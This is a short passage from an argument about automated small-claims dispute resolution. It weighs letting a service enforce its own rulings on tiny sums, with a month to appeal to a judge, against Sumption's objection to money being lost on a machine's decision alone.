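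This would still not help a buyer whose seller ignores the proposal, because she would again have to sue over £20. Parliament could help her by letting the service enforce its own rulings on very small sums unless the loser asked for a judge within a month. Sumption would have to reject that, since someone who never replied would lose money on a machine's decision alone. His objection would leave the buyer without her refund to protect a principle that matters far more in other people's cases.
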